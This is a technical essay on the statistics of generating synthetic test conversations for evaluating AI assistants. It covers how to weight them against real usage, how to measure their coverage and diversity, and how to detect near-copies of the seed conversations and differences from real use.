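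New users account for only part of the drift. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a total of 202,590 conversations. They compared each person's first three active months with the last three, typically 20 months later. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) also found that people gradually brought more sensitive topics, including mental health. A margin from last year may therefore understate the share of conversations that safety teams worry about.

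Sources for the same year can also differ. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), self-expression makes up 16.7% of Australian conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats, compared with 7.5% in OpenAI's global figures. The gap may exist because Australians differ from everyone else, or because people who use a research chatbot differ from ordinary customers.

How much such disagreements matter depends on how unevenly the target model fails. If two sets of margins imply cell shares $\pi_c$ and $\pi'_c$, the prevalence they give differs by at most

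$$|p' - p| \le \tfrac12 \sum_c |\pi'_c - \pi_c| \times (r_{\max} - r_{\min}),$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest failure rates in any cell. If the shares are 12 points apart in total variation distance and failure rates run from 0 to 1%, prevalence can change by no more than 0.12 points. That is small next to a prevalence of 1% and enormous next to one of 0.05%. The practical test is to compute the estimate under several plausible sets of margins, including an old one and one for a weekend, and to publish the range. A failure confined to tax questions would be about eight times as common in mid-April as in May, and its yearly average would describe neither.

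### Text has no finite table

A census form offers a fixed list of answers, so every person falls into exactly one cell. The planner can count the cells before seeing any data and rule some out by logic or law. Conversations have no such list, so someone has to invent one. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) built a scheme of 17 categories by hand from about 100 open-ended requests to chatbots. When they had GPT-4o apply it to 26,070 requests, they found 314 categories that the scheme lacked.

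One request can also belong to several categories. The three largest in that scheme add up to 120% of requests, so the categories can't form a single margin. An analyst would have to treat each category as a separate yes-or-no attribute, and 17 of those make 131,072 cells.

Broad categories keep the table small, but they mix unlike things. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that OpenAI's "practical guidance" category does not separate a question about symptoms from one about religious practice. When they had software group each country's conversations without preset categories, it found 36 to 53 topics per country. The categories for mood are also hard to separate. One of the two researchers read 400 expressive conversations and found that nearly all also contained a request, often one that made no sense without the disclosure. One user listed symptoms and then asked what a newly prescribed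 medicine does. OpenAI counts a message as "expressing" only if the user wants no information or action, so its definition would exclude that question.

"Impossible" also has no fixed meaning for conversations. A user can open by complaining about the assistant's second answer, which looked like a structural zero earlier, if they paste in an old conversation or resume yesterday's argument in a new chat. A planner can safely delete impossible households, but an evaluator who deletes "impossible" conversations is guessing how strange users can be, and may remove the conversations where a model fails.

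Nobody fills in a form for a conversation, so a classifier has to assign each one to its cell, and its mistakes distort the totals for rare cells most. Suppose one kind of conversation makes up 1% of use, and the classifier catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 2% of everything else. It would flag 2.9% of all conversations, and about two thirds of those flags would be wrong. The team would then fit its test set to a total nearly three times the true one.

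A team can test a taxonomy by sorting the same conversations with a second one, such as one based on automatic grouping, and estimating prevalence again. If the estimate changes much, at least one of the taxonomies mixes conversations with very different failure rates. The team can also split a single cell by an attribute not in the table, such as whether the user pastes in a document, and compare failure rates in the two groups. If the rates differ, the team needs to add the attribute to the table or know how common it is. To check the classifier, people should label a few hundred conversations by hand, including enough from the rare cells to estimate both kinds of mistake.

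### Associations that the seed did not supply

Raking preserves the seed's associations between attributes, including their sampling error, as Si and Zhou (2019) stress in *Bayes-raking*. A planner knows where these associations come from, or, if she has no seed, that she has assumed independence. A language model without a seed writes records full of associations from its training text, and nobody has a list of them.

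The team can find out how much its seed contributes by swapping it. It keeps the prompt and all settings fixed, generates one set of cases from seed A and another from seed B, and compares them. In the original seed, topic and mood have an odds ratio of 11. An alternative seed with 2 distressed and 6 calm health conversations, and 3 distressed and 9 calm coding ones, has the same margins but an odds ratio of 1. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the odds ratios in the seeds and $\hat\theta_A$ and $\hat\theta_B$ those in the output, the share of the difference that reaches the output is

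$$s = \frac{\ln\hat\theta_A - \ln\hat\theta_B}{\ln\theta_A - \ln\theta_B}.$$

$s$ is 1 for raking and 0 for a generator whose output doesn't depend on its examples. If the generator's output had odds ratios of 6 and 4, $s$ would be 0.17, so the link between topic and mood would come mostly from the model. With 1,000 independent cases per seed, in roughly the real proportions of topic and mood, the standard error would be about 0.13, which is too large to distinguish 0.17 from 0 but easily small enough to distinguish it from 1.

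A third run with no examples shows what the model produces by itself. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) uses records generated from the same prompt template without examples as its baseline, then varies the examples in a controlled way and measures how much the output changes. If the team's program already sets each case's topic and mood, the team should apply the test to details the program leaves open, such as whether distressed users write shorter messages.

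*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) tests how strong a model's own associations can be in silicon samples, which are survey answers from a language model playing described people. Suchecki and Florès described 14,000 real European Social Survey respondents from 28 countries by 31 attributes, including age, health, income and 21 personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each respondent, and they compared these answers with the respondent's own.

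The paper's main measure is the variation in answers that a simple statistical model can predict from the 31 attributes, divided by the variation in the real people's answers. It is 0.192 for the real people, 0.617 for Gemini (about three times as much) and 0.468 for GPT-5-mini (about two and a half times as much). The paper calls this over-determination, meaning that the description determines a synthetic answer far more than it determines a real person's.

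| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation the description predicts | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variation it does not predict | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Effective number of dimensions | 9.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Correlation with the typical answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the matched person's answer | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The number of dimensions is the number of separate patterns needed to describe people's answers to all 15 questions. Real people's answers need almost ten patterns and the models' answers need about five, so someone who knows a few of a synthetic person's opinions can guess most of the others.

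Repeating the questions did not restore the missing variety. Suchecki and Florès put the same questions to GPT-5-mini three times for each of 1,000 people, and the differences between runs amounted to only 12% of the variation that the attributes leave unexplained among real people. Withholding only the most influential attribute did not make the answers much less dependent on the attributes either, because the second most influential one took its place for 13 of the 15 questions. They did not vary the order of the attributes, and the values always came right before the question, which may have given them extra influence. Gemini ran at a temperature of 0, but GPT-5-mini did not and shows the same pattern.

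A generator told to write as a distressed user asking about health has a task similar to simulating a survey respondent, although conversations differ from survey answers. If it behaves the same way, every such user will be unmistakably distressed, and the test set will lack users whose only sign of distress is a curt question about dosage. The measured gap in failure rates between distressed and calm users would then be wrong. It would most likely be too large if the target model fails by mishandling open distress, and too small if it fails by missing hidden distress.

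Asking a model for many cases in a single reply helps with variety, but it can also distort the associations between attributes. Robinson (2026), in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, had models answer survey questions for 2,000 profiles, with either one or ten respondents per request. Using ten raised the error in the correlations between answers by 48–58% for Qwen3.8-27B and by 114–127% for Llama-3.3-70B, mostly because the relationships came out too strong. When earlier respondents' answers are in the context, the model continues their pattern. Hiding those answers reduced this error but made the margins less accurate.

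### Repetition and the design effect

When a planner draws households from a fitted table, each draw uses fresh random numbers and is independent of the others. Separate calls to a language model also use fresh random numbers, but they share a prompt and a model, and making more calls will not average out the peculiarities of either. For example, if the generator's style reveals that its cases are tests, all 1,000 cases have that fault. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that models fail to sample from probabilities stated in the prompt, and warns against treating each call as a draw from the target population. It reports that giving the model a different persona for each call only changes which fixed answer the model returns.

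Jiang and colleagues provide the best-known evidence of repetition. They had each model answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each and measured the similarity of the answers' embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

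In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two answers to the same request will look alike. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated requests as a reference, and those have similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that express different ideas in response to the same request, and 20–32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is some repetition beyond what the shared request explains, but nobody has collected human answers to the same requests for comparison.

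Their own data still show heavy concentration. They asked 15 models from three companies for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared it to a river. The other responses contained dozens of less common comparisons, and changing the prompt reliably increased variety. This suggests that evaluators can get more varied data by changing prompts, but that switching models may not help much. Since the 15 models mostly chose the same comparison, a second generator may well write the same distressed user as the first.

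Cases written from the same scenario are more alike still, including Bloom's perturbed versions and the team's 50 variants per conversation. Survey statisticians have a formula for this, because they often interview several people in each of a few villages. If there are $m$ cases in each group and the outcomes of two cases in a group have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the overall average is larger than for independent cases by the design effect,

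$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{D}.$$

Each case contributes its own variance, plus $\rho$ times that variance for each of the $m-1$ other cases in its group. If 50 cases are generated in ten groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the design effect is 3, so the set provides about as much information as 17 independent cases. The next table applies the formula to 1,000 cases.

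| How the 1,000 cases arise | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 scenarios, 50 versions each | 169 | 39 | 22 |
| 100 scenarios, 10 versions each | 526 | 182 | 110 |
| 200 scenarios, 5 versions each | 714 | 333 | 217 |
| 500 scenarios, 2 versions each | 909 | 667 | 526 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the team's plan gives about as much precision as 39 independent cases. Writing more variants would hardly help, because the effective number of cases can never exceed the number of scenarios divided by $\rho$, which is 40 here. The team's failure rate of 3% would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points instead of 1. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, largely avoids the problem by basing its 500 scenarios on 454 different posts from online forums. If it used no post more than twice, even a perfect correlation between scenarios from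 the same post would give a design effect of only 1.2.

The correlation in the formula is between outcomes, so similarity of wording cannot stand in for it. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.66 between its model-written scenarios from the same sector and 0.39 between those from different sectors. This shows that the scenarios cluster, but a target model might still fail one and pass its neighbour. The team has to estimate $\rho$ from its results. If $B$ is the mean square between groups and $W$ the mean square within them, as in an ordinary analysis of variance, the estimate is

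$$\hat\rho = \frac{B - W}{B + (m-1)W}.$$

If all 30 of the team's failures come from variants of a single seed conversation, $\hat\rho$ is 0.59 and the set is worth about 33 independent cases. If every seed conversation instead produces one or two failures, $\hat\rho$ is about zero and the set is worth roughly 1,000. The failure rate is 3% in both cases. With only 20 groups the estimate of $\hat\rho$ is rough, so the team should also resample whole groups, keeping each seed conversation together with all its variants, and see how much the failure rate varies. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella resampled whole users in the same way, because one person can contribute hundreds of conversations. Of all the differences they tested between men's and women's shares of work, coursework and personal use, only one remained significant after this resampling and a correction for multiple comparisons.

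Dependence between cases can also help. *SIGMA* (2026), a method that generates scenarios for alignment training, shows the model its earlier ideas so that it will avoid them. Cases generated this way can cover a wider range than independent ones, as long as the team checks for the distortion that Robinson found.

None of these calculations detects what all the cases from one generator have in common. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write scenarios for four areas of emotional support and GPT-5.4 for three others, and found the same differences between families of target models in all seven. That is reassuring, but no area had scenarios from both generators, so a difference between generators could be mistaken for a difference between areas. A team with two generators should have both write cases for every cell and compare their failure rates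 within each.

### When the model's prior is an advantage

If the goal is to reproduce the seed, everything a language model adds from its training counts as contamination. But the seed has only 20 conversations, and the model's training data covers far more situations, including overdoses, payroll errors and people who write in Portuguese. The model can therefore supply plausible cases that no small seed contains.

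Even for associations, a model's biased guess can be more accurate than an estimate from a tiny sample, though this advantage shrinks as real data accumulate. If the team's seed were a fair sample, its estimate of the odds ratio between topic and mood would have a standard error of 1.26 on the logarithmic scale, so it would typically be wrong by a factor of up to 3.5. A model whose built-in odds ratio is within a factor of 3.5 of the truth would do at least as well. With 2,000 conversations in the same proportions, the seed's typical error would shrink to 13%, and the model would have to be within 13% of the truth to do as well.

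Suchecki and Florès's results support a version of this argument. The models' answers tracked the typical answer for a profile better than the answers of the real person with that profile did, because much of a real person's answer is individual. Synthetic respondents can therefore be useful for getting a rough idea of how two broad groups differ. Suchecki and Florès recommend them for that and for trying out questionnaires, but advise against using them to study differences within a group.

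The advantage is greatest in a search for unknown failures, because a case only has to be plausible, whatever its frequency, and a person can read the transcript and judge whether a user might write that. The advantage is weaker for rare attributes, which prompted models tend to leave out, as with the missing frauds and the uninsured. It disappears when the training text contains nothing relevant. If the team's assistant uses an internal ticketing system that no outsider has seen, the generator will invent one that resembles systems described on the public web, and the 20 real conversations will be the only evidence of how people use the real one.

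## Measuring whether the synthetic set covers the real variety

The team now has 1,000 generated conversations and wants to know how much of real use they cover. Suppose the company lets the team label a few hundred real conversations, chosen at random from last month's logs. The team can then compare the two sets one attribute at a time, two at a time, or as whole conversations. A synthetic set can match the real one on the first two comparisons and still fail the third completely.

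### From margins to whole records

The weakest check compares margins, such as the share of conversations about health, and it is weaker still when people compare only the averages of numerical attributes, as they often do. If real opening messages average 100 words but range from three words to a pasted report, a synthetic set of 100-word messages would match the average but have none of the variety. The next check therefore compares the spread, usually measured by the standard deviation. A third compares pairs of attributes, for instance by their odds ratio, and the strongest compares complete records.

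The table shows four real and four synthetic conversations with three yes-or-no attributes.

| Set | Health question | Distressed user | Pasted document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Yes | Yes | No |
| Real | Yes | No | Yes |
| Real | No | Yes | Yes |
| Real | No | No | No |
| Synthetic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Synthetic | Yes | No | No |
| Synthetic | No | Yes | No |
| Synthetic | No | No | Yes |

Each attribute is present in half of each set, so the margins and spreads agree. The pairs also agree, because each combination of values for any two attributes occurs exactly once in each set. But the sets have no complete record in common. If the assistant gives dangerous advice only when a distressed user pastes a document and asks about health, it fails in 25% of the synthetic conversations and in none of the real ones. If the two sets were swapped, the test would miss a failure that occurs in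 a quarter of real conversations.

### How silicon samples do on each check

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, applied all these kinds of check to survey answers. They used 14 demographic attributes to describe 2,012 real respondents in Singapore to GPT-5.4, and generated 30 synthetic versions of each respondent. The model answered eight questions about the effects of immigration and 19 about whether acts such as divorce or tax evasion are justifiable. In one setup it answered a few questions per request, and in the other it answered all of them at once.

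| Check against the real respondents | A few questions per request | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the mean, in real standard deviations | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Share of the real standard deviation kept | 24% | 23% |
| Agreement on pairwise associations, immigration | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Agreement on pairwise associations, ethics | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Mismatch in overall structure, immigration | 0.61 | 0.47 |
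| Mismatch in overall structure, ethics | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The agreement figures are correlations between the real and synthetic strengths of association, so 1 means perfect agreement. For the last two rows, Lam and colleagues drew a map for each set of respondents, placing two answers close together if the same people tend to give both. They then rotated and rescaled the synthetic map to fit the real one as closely as possible. A mismatch of 0 means the fitted maps are identical, and 1 means they have no resemblance. Resampling the real respondents gave a mismatch of at most 0.0004.

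The loss of spread is partly due to eight questions on which all 60,360 synthetic respondents gave the same answer. Seven of these concern acts such as theft, bribery and terrorism, which the model rated "never justifiable" every time. The other 19 questions kept about a third of the real spread on average. A conversation generator with the same flaw would never produce a user who sees nothing wrong with benefits fraud, and safety evaluators need such users.

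Models keep more of the real spread in answers when they are given more information. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three open models 28 of each Taiwanese respondent's real answers, plus the population's answer shares, and had them predict 14 other answers. Averaged across questions, the models' predictions kept 67% to 85% of the real standard deviation, and those of a random forest, a standard statistical method trained on other respondents, kept 72%. Some of the narrowing therefore comes from prediction itself, because a best guess for each person leaves out whatever makes that person differ from similar people. The share also varied widely between questions. One model's predictions had 32% of the real spread on whether a strong leader would be good for the country and 124% on independence or unification with China.

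Synthetic data often match human data best on the least demanding checks. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found that four models reproduced the overall distribution of answers to American and international surveys reasonably well, but made the gaps between groups two to four times too large. Smith (2026) likewise reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that synthetic respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an unpublished experiment on instant-noodle purchases in Korea, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. The models reproduced how purchases changed with the experimental conditions, but none matched the human distribution of the number of packets bought as well as a baseline that used the same pooled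 human distribution for every condition.

### Measuring coverage by nearest neighbours

Kim and Bansal's feasibility and recall metrics count exact matches with a known population. With 100 survey questions or free text, almost no records match exactly, so researchers treat each record as a point and check whether it has a close neighbour in the other set.

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, developed the standard version for images. Let $X_1,\dots,X_N$ be the real records and $Y_1,\dots,Y_M$ the generated ones. Around each real record, draw a sphere $B_k(X_i)$ that just reaches its $k$-th nearest real neighbour, and do the same for the generated records among themselves. Then

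$$\text{precision} = \frac1M\sum_{j}\mathbf 1\Big[Y_j\in\bigcup_i B_k(X_i)\Big],\qquad \text{recall} = \frac1N\sum_{i}\mathbf 1\Big[X_i\in\bigcup_j B_k(Y_j)\Big].$$

Precision is the share of generated records that land near real ones, and recall is the share of real records that lie near generated ones. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used $k=3$ with 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images.

An isolated record is far from its neighbours, so its sphere is huge, which can make both precision and recall misleading. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes an extreme case, in which a generator copies only the two real records furthest from each other. It gets perfect precision because its output is real, and almost perfect recall because the spheres around the two copies contain nearly all the other real records. Park and Kim (2023), in *Probabilistic Precision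 and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models*, also found that nearest-neighbour measures are sensitive to outliers and fail to detect some changes in the distribution.

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed replacements that use only the spheres around real records:

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j}\sum_{i}\mathbf 1\big[Y_j\in B_k(X_i)\big],\qquad \text{coverage} = \frac1N\sum_{i}\mathbf 1\big[\text{some } Y_j\in B_k(X_i)\big].$$

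Density counts how many spheres each generated record falls into, so a record in a crowded region adds more to the score than a record beside an outlier. It averages 1 when both sets come from the same distribution and can exceed 1. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) found density unreliable for very large samples. Coverage is the share of real records whose sphere contains at least one generated record. The two copied records would score badly on coverage because they fall into few of the real spheres.

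Naeem and colleagues tested the measures on artificial data with ten clusters, gradually moving the generated points into one of them. Recall hardly changed until that cluster held 90% of the points, while coverage fell steadily. Coverage still largely ignores proportions, because one neighbour is enough to cover a real record. It also treats near and distant misses alike, so if no generated record falls inside any sphere, coverage is zero however far away they are.

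### The respondent coverage gap

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, keep the distances. Let $H$ be a set of human respondents, $G$ a generated set of the same size, and $\delta(u;S)$ the distance from respondent $u$ to the nearest other respondent in $S$. Let $d^{95}_{H\to G}$ be the 95th percentile of $\delta(u;G)$ over all humans $u$ in $H$, and define the other directions in the same way. The respondent coverage gap (RCG) and its companion, the off-support ratio (OSR), are

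$$\text{RCG} = \frac{d^{95}_{H\to G}}{d^{95}_{H\to H}},\qquad \text{OSR} = \frac{d^{95}_{G\to H}}{d^{95}_{H\to H}}.$$

The distance between two respondents is the average difference between their answers, with each question scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose 95% of real people have another real person within a distance of 0.30, but the distance must increase to 0.36 for 95% of them to have a generated person within it. The coverage gap is 0.36/0.30, or 1.2. A second human sample should score about 1 on both ratios.

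A coverage gap above 1 can arise in two ways, which the off-support ratio helps distinguish. In contraction, the generated people cluster around typical ones, leaving unusual people without a neighbour, and the off-support ratio is below 1. In off-support drift, the generated people have combinations of answers unlike any real person's, and the off-support ratio is above 1. In Kumagae and Kaneko's two artificial examples, the coverage gap is about the same, at 2.06 and 2.17, but the off-support ratio is 0.55 for contraction and 2.24 for drift. A team whose test set has contracted needs new kinds of conversation, which reweighting cannot supply. If the set has drifted, the team also needs to remove the unrealistic users.

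Kumagae and Kaneko used 100 questions from each of two surveys of US residents, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. They formed hundreds of groups of at least 100 real members, each defined by up to eight attributes (women in their thirties, for example). Each of six models generated 100 respondents per group, which the researchers compared with 50 random draws of 100 real members.

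| Source of respondents | RCG, values | RCG, elections | OSR, values | OSR, elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Independent draws from human margins | 1.16 | 1.25 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 1.33 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 1.35 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.35 | 1.01 | 1.14 |
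| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.27 | 1.37 | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.27 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

The Gaussian copula is a statistical model that preserves the share of each answer to every question and links each pair of questions through a correlation. The independent draws preserve no links between a person's answers, yet they covered the real respondents better than any of the language models did. Three of the language models contracted on both surveys, and the other three drifted on the election survey.

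The comparison favours the statistical baselines, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to human answers from the same groups, and the language models never saw those answers. When they instead fitted the copula to the answers of 100 other people from each group, its coverage gap was 1.09 on the values survey and 1.11 on the election survey, still better than every language model. But those 100 people had answered the same questions, so the results show how much real data helps, and a team without such data could not fit a copula. With a few hundred labelled conversations, a team could fit one to the labels, draw combinations of attributes from it, and have the language model write a conversation for each. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites another comparison, in which a Gaussian copula only matched the best language-model respondents.

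Correcting the margins of the language models' output removes part of the baselines' advantage. Kumagae and Kaneko changed as few generated answers as possible, or moved them the shortest possible distance along the scale, until each question's shares matched the human ones. This lowered the coverage gap to 1.13–1.15 on the values survey and 1.18–1.23 on the election survey, which is better than independent draws but worse than the copula. On average, the correction removed about two fifths of the excess over 1, and the rest comes from how answers combine within a person.

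Some pairwise checks miss this problem. One published score correlates the average answers of different groups. On the values survey, the independent draws scored 0.994, while two halves of the human data scored 0.995. Shuffling each question's answers among the members of a group doesn't change the group's averages, so the score stays the same even though each person's answers no longer fit together. Evaluators who want to check associations should compute them across individual conversations.

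### What narrowed the gap

Kumagae and Kaneko tested several changes, including larger models, on a smaller selection of groups. Moving from GPT-5.4 nano to GPT-5.4 reduced the coverage gap from 1.27 to 1.20 on the values survey and from 1.39 to 1.26 on the election survey. Moving from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced it from 1.36 to 1.25 on the election survey but raised it slightly on the values survey. The larger models had lower off-support ratios in every comparison, from 0.69 to 0.84, so their synthetic respondents were more plausible but clustered more around typical people.

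The main experiment showed the models at most three of a respondent's earlier answers, which makes it harder to produce a coherent person. Showing all the earlier answers reduced the gap for every model on both surveys, by between 0.01 and 0.12. Two of the twelve results were clearly better than independent draws, but none of the twelve matched the copula.

Generating more respondents also narrowed the gap, but slowly. With 10,000 per group instead of 100, three open models had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the values survey and 1.15 to 1.17 on the election survey. These figures overstate the models' coverage, because any larger set is more likely to contain a close neighbour for each person. With 10,000 respondents per group, independent draws reached 1.00 and 1.08 on the two surveys, and the copula reached 0.85 and 0.87. The researchers extrapolated that the models would need hundreds of thousands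 of respondents per group to reach 1.

Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 never changed a model's gap by more than 0.033. For Qwen3.5-9B on the values survey, the same increase raised the off-support ratio from 0.81 to 1.09. The extra randomness replaced typical synthetic people with unrealistic ones, without covering many more of the real people.

All of this is indirect evidence about test conversations, because a survey respondent picks from fixed answers, while a generated user writes freely and reacts to the assistant. The survey prompts also described a person by a few attributes, whereas the team's prompts contain example conversations. Kumagae and Kaneko did not test methods for increasing variety, such as verbalized sampling or random strings. The team therefore can't assume that its coverage gap is between 1.2 and 1.4. It can measure the gap by labelling 100 real and 100 generated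 conversations on, say, 30 attributes and treating the labels as survey answers.

### Copies of the seed

A generator can also stay too close to its seed. If the team measured coverage against the 20 seed conversations, the score would be nearly perfect, because each has 50 variants around it. To measure coverage, the team needs real conversations that the generator has not seen. The seed is the right reference for checking whether the generator has produced copies.

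If $S$ is the seed, the usual ratio is

$$C = \frac{\text{median of } \delta(v;S) \text{ over generated records } v}{\text{median of } \delta(s;S) \text{ over seed records } s}.$$

Kumagae and Kaneko describe this ratio as a privacy measure and treat values below 1 as a cause for concern. If seed conversations are typically 0.4 from their nearest neighbour in the seed and the variants are typically 0.1 from their nearest seed conversation, $C$ is 0.25. The median can miss a few exact copies among 1,000 records, so the team should also list the smallest distances and read those pairs. A related test flags a generated record if it is closer to its nearest seed record than that seed record is to any other seed record.

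If the seed contains real users' conversations, a near-copy can reveal what one of them said. Changing the name does not help much if the variant keeps an unusual job, a rare diagnosis and the date of an operation. Distance from the original is not a reliable measure of this risk, because a complete rewording can keep every identifying fact, while a variant with the same wording and invented facts may be harmless. Before sharing a test set, someone has to check which of the original facts remain in it.

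Near-copies also inflate the number of cases. The team should group near-copies together when it calculates the design effect, or keep one from each group and weight it appropriately for that kind of conversation. It should also find out whether the developers trained the new model on any of the 20 bad conversations. If they did, good results on near-copies may show only that the model learned those examples.

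### When the records are texts

For free text, evaluators usually compute distances between embeddings. In a survey, each question has a known weight in the distance, but nobody chooses how much each feature of a text counts in an embedding distance. Two messages about the same medicine may be very close even if one user is calm and the other desperate, and a change of language may affect the distance more or less than a change of topic.

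The choice of embedding can greatly change measured coverage, as Naeem and colleagues showed in work on images and sound. When they compared real and generated recordings of spoken digits, coverage was 0.020 using a network trained on photographs and 0.653 using an untrained network. The higher score agreed better with the range of digits they could hear. An embedding trained on tidy web text could likewise misjudge conversations full of error logs, but their experiment doesn't show that it would.

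Before relying on an embedding, the team can test it on 50 conversations. They change one safety-relevant detail in each, such as whether the user mentions an overdose, and measure how far the conversation moves in the embedding space. If those distances are tiny compared with the usual distance between neighbouring conversations, the team can't use the embedding to detect that the synthetic set is missing users with that detail.

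Embedding-based diversity scores need no real data. The simplest is the average similarity between pairs of generated texts. The Vendi score, which Geng and colleagues used to compare ways of prompting, turns the whole table of similarities into an effective number of distinct texts. If $K$ is that table for $n$ texts, with 1 on the diagonal, and $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, then

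$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big).$$

$V$ is 20 for 1,000 texts that fall into 20 equal groups, identical within each group and completely dissimilar between groups. But $V$ depends heavily on the embedding. If one embedding gives every pair in a set of 1,000 texts a similarity of 0.6 and another gives every pair 0.4, $V$ is about 31 with the first and about 123 with the second. A score therefore needs a comparison, ideally the score of 1,000 real conversations with the same embedding.

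Even if the synthetic set scored the same as the real conversations, that would not show that it covers their variety, because a set entirely about cooking could score the same as one entirely about medicine.

### A reference of only 20 conversations

Nearest-neighbour measures become nearly useless with a very small reference set. If the real and generated records come from the same distribution, Naeem and colleagues' formula for the expected coverage is

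$$E[\text{coverage}] = 1-\prod_{l=1}^{k}\frac{N-l}{M+N-l}.$$

With 10,000 of each and $k=5$, the expected coverage is 0.969, so a much lower score signals a problem. Now suppose that $N$ is 20 and only 50 of the team's 1,000 cases resemble real use. With $M=50$, the formula gives an expected coverage of at least 99.9%, even though 95% of the test set is unrealistic. The spheres are too large, because each one reaches the fifth nearest of only 19 other conversations. With $k=1$, the expected coverage is at least 72%, but covering or missing a single real conversation changes the score by five percentage points. The respondent coverage gap is also unstable, because the 95th percentile of 20 distances depends on the one or two most isolated conversations.

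With so few real conversations, it is better for people to read each one beside its closest test cases and decide whether any would test the same thing. If the team does this with 20 conversations drawn at random from the logs and kept out of the seed, and finds a match for every one, the test set could still lack a match for up to 14% of real use, at 95% confidence. With 300 conversations and a match for each, that limit falls to 1%. The original 20 seed conversations can't be used to calculate either limit because they are not a random sample.

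## Measuring whether test cases can be told from real use

A synthetic set can have a close neighbour for every real conversation and still look artificial, because the generated conversations may all share a feature that distinguishes them from real ones. Statisticians look for such features by mixing real and synthetic records and training a classifier to separate them. If the classifier does no better than guessing, it can't detect a difference between the two sets.

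### Training a classifier on both sets

Take $n_1$ real records and $n_2$ synthetic ones, let $N = n_1 + n_2$, and let $c = n_2/N$ be the synthetic share. The classifier, often a logistic regression, gives each record a probability $\hat p_i$ of being synthetic, known as its propensity score. The usual summary is the propensity score mean squared error,

$$\text{pMSE} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - c)^2 .$$

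If the classifier learns nothing, every $\hat p_i$ equals $c$ and the score is 0. If it separates the sets perfectly, real records get 0, synthetic ones get 1, and the score is $c(1-c)$. That score is 0.25 when the sets are the same size, but much lower when one is far larger. For the team's 20 seed conversations and 1,000 variants, perfect separation would score only 0.019.

Even a perfect synthesiser scores above 0, because a classifier finds chance differences between any two finite samples. Snoke, Raab and colleagues (2016), in *General and specific utility measures for synthetic data*, worked out how far above. For a logistic regression with $k$ parameters, including the intercept, a correct synthesiser has an expected score of

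$$E[\text{pMSE}] = \frac{(k-1)(1-c)^2c}{N},$$

which is $(k-1)/(8N)$ with equal halves. Dividing the observed score by this value gives a ratio that is about 1 for a correct synthesiser.

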